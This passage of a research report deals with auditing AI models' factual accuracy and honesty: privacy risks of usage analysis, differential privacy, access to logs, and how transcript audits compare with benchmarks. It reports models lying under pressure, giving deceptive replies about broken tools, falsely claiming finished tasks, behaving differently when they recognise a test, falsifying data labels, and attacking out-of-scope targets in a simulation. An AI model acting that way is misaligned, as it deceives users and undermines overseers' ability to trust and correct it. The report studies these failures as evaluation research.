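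Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It doesn't reveal which weeks a study covers until afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and a random sample would leave out most of the planted ones. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of published results. The team identified nobody, although it linked one group to a popular open-source program. It worked from finished results, so it did not test planting. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send AI services very large numbers of conversations.

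Anthropic's argument is convincing for a randomly chosen user, whose conversation probably isn't in the sample, but weaker for someone an insider wants to expose. An audit can avoid most of the risk because calculating an error rate requires only counts, and the attack extracted secrets from descriptions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying usage already sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They think the system could still leak information about rare conversations, but they haven't tested this.

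### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data, whatever an attacker already knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E:

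Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, adding the grant applicant's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely (ignoring δ), so someone who sees the result learns little about whether the conversation was included. The factor rises to about 148 if ε is 5 and about 72 billion if ε is 25, which guarantees almost nothing.

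The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise. Suppose 450 of 10,000 conversations contain a false claim. One conversation can change that count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the typical noise is about 1.4 conversations, which would move the 4.5% error rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Protecting a person instead of a single conversation requires more noise. If the auditor counts at most 20 conversations per user, the noise is 20 times as large, or about 28 conversations. That moves the overall rate by about 0.3 points, which is tolerable. But if only 200 of the conversations are about grants, and nine of those contain a false claim, the noise would be about three times as large as the count itself. An audit can therefore protect users with little effect on its overall error rate, but it has to give up much of the detail about small topics.

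Descriptions in words suffer far more. Urania is a version of Clio with differential privacy. It adds noise when it forms the groups, measures their sizes and picks keywords, and a model then writes each description from the keywords alone. Liu and colleagues tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how well its descriptions covered the topics that a version of Clio without such guarantees had found. The total ε in this table adds up the separate steps:

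| Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.907 |
| About 17 | 0.723 |
| About 5 | 0.078 |

Between the last two rows, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee applies to each conversation, not to each person, so it is weaker for someone who talks to the assistant every day.

Even a weak privacy guarantee gave some protection against the attack used on Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues ran the same attack on Urania at ε = 25, again with Claude models, 48% of the diseases they named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio.

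Google researchers have since reduced the loss of quality that privacy protection causes. In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) have a model list keywords for each conversation, add noise to the keyword counts and keep only the common keywords. A second model turns these into topics. Under stricter privacy, fewer keywords survive and Calliope's topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become close to random. Calliope did better than Urania on tests that took the topics' names into account, and about equally well on most others. However, if no keyword survives, the second model generates topics from its general knowledge. An auditor using Calliope to list the kinds of false claim in a set of transcripts might then get a plausible list that isn't based on the transcripts.

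### Consent, retention and data protection law

Anthropic's studies with outside researchers sampled conversations with Claude Code, its coding agent, only from consumers whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues applied the same restriction at OpenAI. Agreeing to this use isn't quite the same as agreeing that an outside auditor may read the conversation, so an outsider who wants the transcripts themselves should ask users separately.

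Deletion rules can remove a transcript before its predictions can be scored. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, OpenAI normally keeps temporary chats and API output for up to 30 days. If the applicant used a temporary chat on 12 February, it would be deleted before the assistant's prediction came due on 31 March. The auditor would have to extract the prediction before the chat was deleted and keep only a version that doesn't mention the clinic, such as "The Alder Fund will likely answer applicants by 31 March 2026".

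European data protection law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on what counts as anonymous were still a draft in August 2026. As Anthropic summarises them, the data must not single out one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about them. The British regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person using public sources, could identify anyone. A table of error rates should pass these tests. The rewritten claim about the clinic's rent fails all of them, although it names nobody. An auditor who stores such claims should assume that the law still applies, and delete them once the verdicts are final.

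### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a company's privacy promises. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* wants users' conversations as evidence for its claim that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the demand for indefinite retention is over and that users again control their deleted chats.

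Magistrate Judge Ona Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She found the conversations relevant and the safeguards sufficient, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, and OpenAI says it has complied. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

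The *Times* and other publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had selected, and redacted the rest so heavily that the sample was "unusable". MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI* describes an earlier complaint that the redactions had removed the publishers' own website addresses. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the main question, whether training on the articles was legal, was still before the judge in early November.

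An auditor could have the same problem with redaction. Deleting web addresses protects users who pasted in private links, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether a source the model cited exists. It would help if the company's software checked each citation and then replaced the address with a label such as "public news site". The case also gives auditors a reason to keep as little data as possible, since a court could demand their copies too.

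### How an outsider could get access

Companies can rarely share private conversations, so outside auditors have to choose between partial views.

| Route | What the auditor can read | Main risk to users | Main gap in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets with consent | Everything published | Nobody can recall a published conversation | Old models and unusual users |
| Donated histories | Whatever donors hand over | The donor's history may describe other people | People who would not donate |
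| Audit inside the company | Usually only totals | A leak through the published results | Nobody outside can check the verdicts |
| Public replies | Posts that anyone can see | More attention to posts that users may regret | All private conversations |

A public dataset such as WildChat can stand in loosely for private logs, but it is a poor substitute for studying dishonesty that involves tools. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to compare newer public datasets, collected with consent, with their own private traffic. This seems a modest request, since companies would publish only how closely the two agree.

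Donation can give an auditor much fresher material. Zaman and Garimella recruited people through a website for paid online tasks, explained the research and paid them above the local minimum wage for their exported histories. The researchers analysed only the users' messages, but an auditor could use the same method to collect the model's replies. The auditor can also ask donors how things turned out, which no log contains. The grant applicant could report whether the fund answered by the end of March. But people who do paid tasks online differ from other users, and those with the most sensitive histories are presumably the least likely to take part.

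The best test so far of access through a company is the pilot in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people misuse Claude. Its staff also checked the results before sharing them, and altered or removed groups that covered 3% to 4.3% of conversations. Gaps of that size would matter in an audit, because the whole error rate may be only about 4%.

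None of the three teams measured how often Claude's claims were true, and the system would make that difficult. Claude answers the questions about its own conversations, so it may approve mistakes that it shares with the model under audit. It also tends to find a fault in every conversation if the question doesn't allow the answer "none". The teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. For the same reason, an auditor couldn't measure Claude's sensitivity and specificity as a grader on that traffic.

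One solution is to let a few vetted outsiders read a small random sample on the company's own machines, and to publish only counts from the rest. Checking 1,000 claims would take roughly 130 replies at gpt-5-thinking's rate of about 7.5 claims each, so the outsiders would see perhaps 130 conversations instead of 250,000. They should draw the sample themselves so that the company can't leave out awkward cases. In the *Times* case, OpenAI gave similar access to its training data on laptops in one room in San Francisco. The news plaintiffs complain that their lawyers had to fly across the country repeatedly to use it, so an auditor should agree on practical terms before the work starts.

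## How the audit compares with prompted tests

Prompted tests avoid these privacy problems because researchers write the questions themselves. They usually also know the right answers in advance, which makes the tests cheap to run. Most published figures on models' truthfulness or honesty come from prompted tests.

### Short factual questions

SimpleQA is a set of difficult trivia questions, each with one short, correct answer. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly without web access and had a "hallucination rate" of 40%. The figures for o3 were 54% and 46%, which add up to 100%, so the rate must be the share of all questions that a model got wrong. That means gpt-5-thinking left the other 5% unanswered.

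Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the same term for something else. Their test, which the company Artificial Analysis runs, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grader marks each answer correct, partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and then:

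hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Applying both definitions to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, along with a third that counts only attempted questions, gives very different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
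|---|---|---|---|
| All questions (OpenAI) | 40% | 46% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 42% | 46% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly (Artificial Analysis) | 89% | 100% | 33% |

The mini model is the best of the three in the first and last rows and the worst in the middle one. The 81% hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues report for GPT-5 is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong (81% of the other 61%).

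The latest results, as of 1 November 2026, are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which ranks models by a net score, the percentage of questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was only 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so Fable 5.1's was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones.

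The lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. In April, Artificial Analysis listed 17% as the lowest, for a version of Grok 4.20. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this alone shouldn't lower the rate much, because the rate excludes correct answers.

### Asking for a probability

A tester can ask a model for its confidence as a number, while an auditor who finds the word "likely" in a transcript has to guess what number it stands for. *PIE* (2025) reproduces one prompt for an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%, with no explanation, and another for the probability that each of several earlier guesses is correct.

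*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares three ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer. The first asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to the word "true", which requires access to the model's token probabilities. The second asks for a percentage, and the third offers a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". The study applies each method to all four options of a multiple-choice question, because a good forecaster should also give low confidence to the wrong options.

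Asking about several answers can expose overconfidence that a single question would miss. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model produce alternative answers, then asks separately how confident it is in each. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the Alder Fund began in 2019, 70% confident that it began in 2018 and 65% confident that it began in 2017. At most one of these dates can be right, but the confidences add up to 215%. Dividing by that total would lower the confidence in 2019 to 37%.

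*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. For example, an assistant asked directly might give a 60% probability that the fund began in 2019. That could be perfectly calibrated, but if the assistant still writes "The fund began in 2019" in a letter, the applicant who receives it doesn't see the 60%.

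### Eliciting a belief and then applying pressure

A model that knows the right answer may still state a wrong one, and MASK is a test of this. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each example works like this:

1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to make a false statement tempting. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from a different figure.
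2. The tester asks about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester adds two related questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief.
4. A grader works out what each reply asserts. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

The prompted test checks whether a model's statements match its beliefs, so a model that sticks to a mistaken belief passes. The ten models listed in the paper lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An auditor therefore can't conclude from a fall in a model's error rate that the model has become more honest.

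MASK scores also need careful interpretation. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, defines honesty as the share of examples without a lie. Evasive replies and examples where the model has no belief therefore count as honest, and they make up about 25% to 35% of the total. A model near the top that scores about 96% may have given a plainly honest answer in only 61% to 71% of examples.

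The grading is also too inaccurate for scores that high. The automatic procedure agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. That was good enough to distinguish a model that lied in 27% of cases from one that lied in 63%. For models that lie in about 4% of cases, the grader's mistakes could easily outnumber the lies, unless it makes far fewer mistakes on those models' replies.

A model can also improve on one test of honesty while doing worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. But it is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. An audit that compares the model's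 reports of its actions with its tool calls might therefore show an improvement even though the model scores worse on MASK.

### Asking the model to confess

A tester can also ask a model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, the reward for a confession depends only on its honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

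In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" without getting the counts right, then wrote in its confession that it had failed.

OpenAI estimates a 4.4% probability, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model broke an instruction and did not confess. This appears to be a share of all cases, not only those in which it broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

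Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. That limits the method as a check on facts, because a model that wrongly gives 2019 as the year the fund began won't confess the error if it hasn't detected it. The method could be more useful for claims about the model's own actions, such as "I've checked the fund's page". OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and has not trained confessions at large scale.

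### Why 40% and 4.5% can both be right

gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but only 4.5% of its claims were wrong on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. The first figure is about nine times the second, although both describe the same model.

Part of the gap arises because the model answered SimpleQA from memory but could browse the web for the ChatGPT-like prompts. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking suggest that search roughly halves the share of answers with errors on ordinary prompts. A similar effect here would explain a factor of two in the gap. Search may help more on SimpleQA, where each question has a definite answer to look up.

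The unit of counting could matter even more. A SimpleQA answer is a single difficult claim, whereas a typical reply from gpt-5-thinking contains about 7.5 claims, many of them easy. If the model answered each SimpleQA question with a reply of that length, and all the added claims were true, it would make 40 false claims per 100 replies. Those replies would contain about 750 claims, so the error rate would be 5.3%, without any change in what the model knows.

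The remaining difference is the difficulty of the questions, but its size is hard to determine. When measured by response, the SimpleQA error rate is still 40%, while between 4.8% and 34% of responses in the ChatGPT-like sample contained an error. The SimpleQA rate could therefore be anywhere from slightly higher to eight times as high. OpenAI could separate the causes by running SimpleQA with browsing and the ChatGPT-like prompts without it, then counting errors by both claim and response. The card's hallucination results include neither run.

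The same card allows a more useful comparison, of how much each measure improved between two models:

| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions answered wrongly | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| False claims, ChatGPT-like prompts | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
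| Deceptive replies, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Replies flagged as deceptive, ChatGPT-like prompts | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

All six measures favour the newer model, but SimpleQA shows a much smaller drop in false claims than the audit does. Lack of browsing doesn't explain the difference, because even with browsing turned off, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on other prompts that called for long factual answers. The tests with broken tools and missing images, by contrast, suggest a bigger drop in deception than the realistic prompts do. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled tools and missing inputs, so those tests resembled its training.

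A comparison of two models can't show how well such tests predict behaviour in general. Williams and colleagues have somewhat broader evidence, though it concerns disallowed content such as sexual material, not honesty. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as often as chance would, while replay predicted it in 12.

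### Whether a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will make it look more honest than it is. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 sort the model's conversations into real ones and tests. They also ran two monitors on the model's chain of thought. One searched for signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

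| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
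| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replayed traffic looks almost the same as real traffic on all three measures, which strongly supports using real conversations. The first column shows only that a model can identify a test when asked, so it may overstate how often the model noticed while answering. The copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It recognized nearly every AIME problem as a test, yet the model reasoned about grading in only 1.46% of them. The other two columns may understate how often the model noticed, because they miss anything it doesn't write down.

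The close match for replay may also be a best case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in a chat product. Agent tasks are harder to replay realistically. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and simulated the tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

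Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. It received about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the difference.

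Prompted test results can be hard to interpret when the model shows awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

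Test recognition is probably a much smaller problem for factual questions than for tests of honesty. A model that recognises SimpleQA may guess more or less often, but recognising the test doesn't give it the answer unless it saw the questions in training.

### What prompted tests do better

Prompted tests can create situations that almost never occur in a sample of ordinary conversations, or that are too dangerous to wait for. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where it seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. It could not reach any real systems. A transcript audit could discover such behaviour only after the model had attacked a real target.

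For failures of this kind, the two methods measure different parts of the same quantity:

rate in ordinary use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

A test with broken browsing tools estimates the second factor, which was 11% for gpt-5-thinking. If transcripts showed that tools break in one conversation in 1,000, the model would deceive users in this way in about 11 of every 100,000 conversations. An auditor would need several hundred thousand transcripts to measure that rate directly. The calculation assumes the staged failures resemble real ones, which the auditor can check by reading some transcripts where tools broke.

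Outsiders can also repeat a prompted test whenever a company releases a model, without the company's permission or anyone's private data. Developers could train on published questions, but this doesn't seem to have happened much with AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, scores on the public and the unpublished questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### From a direct question to a long reply

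A good result on short questions is useful to an auditor only if it carries over to the long replies that people receive. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* with 3,000 questions, five on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. They asked 16 models each question alone, then asked for all five facts about a topic in one longer request.

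For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both the short question and the long reply or wrong in both. If the two results were unrelated, they would match for about 51% of facts in a model with accuracies of 45% and 40%, so short questions do help predict which facts a model will get right in a long reply. But most of the matches were facts that the models got wrong both times. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions, and within the long replies accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. A test of single questions will therefore tend to overstate a model's accuracy in a long letter or report.

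They also found that errors come in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with 45% when no error came immediately before it. They interpret this as errors leading to more errors. But half the topics were very popular and half very obscure, so a run of errors may just indicate an obscure topic. The models were also small (1 to 12 billion parameters), and the gap could be narrower for the much larger models most people use.

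There is less evidence on confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* tests it on both short questions and biographies, but uses only two small models for the biographies because checking the biographies was expensive. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues mention UNCLE, a benchmark that pairs short and long prompts to study how models express uncertainty but analyses the two separately. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, either as they write it or when going through a fixed text. The fixed-text setting is close to what an auditor could do with a transcript.

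All of these studies prompt models for their confidence in some form. None compares the probabilities a model gives on request with the hedges it chooses for itself in ordinary conversations, so it is unclear whether good calibration on request predicts good calibration in free text. It may not, because Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were far more informative when it was instructed to hedge, and the same hedge can mean different things in different kinds of task.

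### Using both methods

| Question | Transcript audit | Prompted test |
|---|---|---|
| How often are the model's claims false in ordinary use? | Yes, for the conversations it covers | No |
| Can the model give the right answer when asked? | Only by inference | Yes |
| Does it contradict its own beliefs? | Sometimes, if the chain of thought is available | Yes, under the pressures that the test applies |
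| Did it do what it reported doing? | Yes, if the tool calls are available | Yes, in staged tasks |
| Is its confidence calibrated? | Only after someone turns words into numbers | Yes, for confidence given on request |
| How does it behave in rare or dangerous situations? | Rarely | Yes, if the model takes the situation for real |
| Can outsiders repeat the measurement? | Rarely | Usually |

An auditor can combine the audit with prompted tests by taking claims from transcripts and later asking the model about them directly. If the assistant told the grant applicant that the Alder Fund began in 2019, the auditor would ask the same version of the model, in several new conversations, "When did the Alder Fund begin?" The question must not mention 2019, because the model might just agree with it. As in MASK, the auditor would also ask one or two indirect questions, such as how old the fund was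 in 2024, to check whether the answers are consistent.

Suppose the fund actually began in 2017. The direct answers would then suggest different explanations for the false claim:

| Direct answers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| 2019 every time | The model is mistaken |
| A different year each time | It presented a guess as a fact |
| 2017 every time | It could have given the right year, and something in the conversation changed the answer |

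The last result could be a mistake rather than a lie, because models also get facts wrong in long replies when they have no reason to deceive anyone. To control for this, the auditor needs to request the same facts in a neutral piece of writing of similar length. Suppose the model gets 2,000 facts right when asked directly, but gets 90 of them wrong in the original conversations and 40 wrong in the neutral versions. Length and complexity could account for about 40 of the 90 errors. The other 50 or so would need another explanation, such as a user's mistaken belief. The auditor could test that explanation by replaying the conversation without the sentence in which the user mentioned 2019.

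True claims should go through the same procedure, because they can be dishonest too. If the original reply drew on a web page or the user's files, the auditor has to include them with the question. Facts that exist only in the conversation, such as the clinic's debts, don't need a direct question. MASK likewise skips the neutral questions when its prompt already contains the facts.

A bare question about a founding date looks like a test, so it is safer to put it inside an ordinary request. The auditor also has to ask before the company withdraws that version of the model. An outsider with donated transcripts could do all this through the developer's public API, but could not ask for a confession, because that requires a model trained to write one.

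The same procedure could supply the missing evidence on calibration. For each claim, the auditor would ask the model for a probability and compare it with the wording in the transcript and the fact-checker's verdict. Asking about several possible answers would be better than quoting the model's own sentence back to it, because models are overconfident in their own responses. If claims the model rates at 60% appear in letters without a hedge as often as claims it rates at 95%, its ability to give calibrated probabilities when asked doesn't help the people who read the letters.
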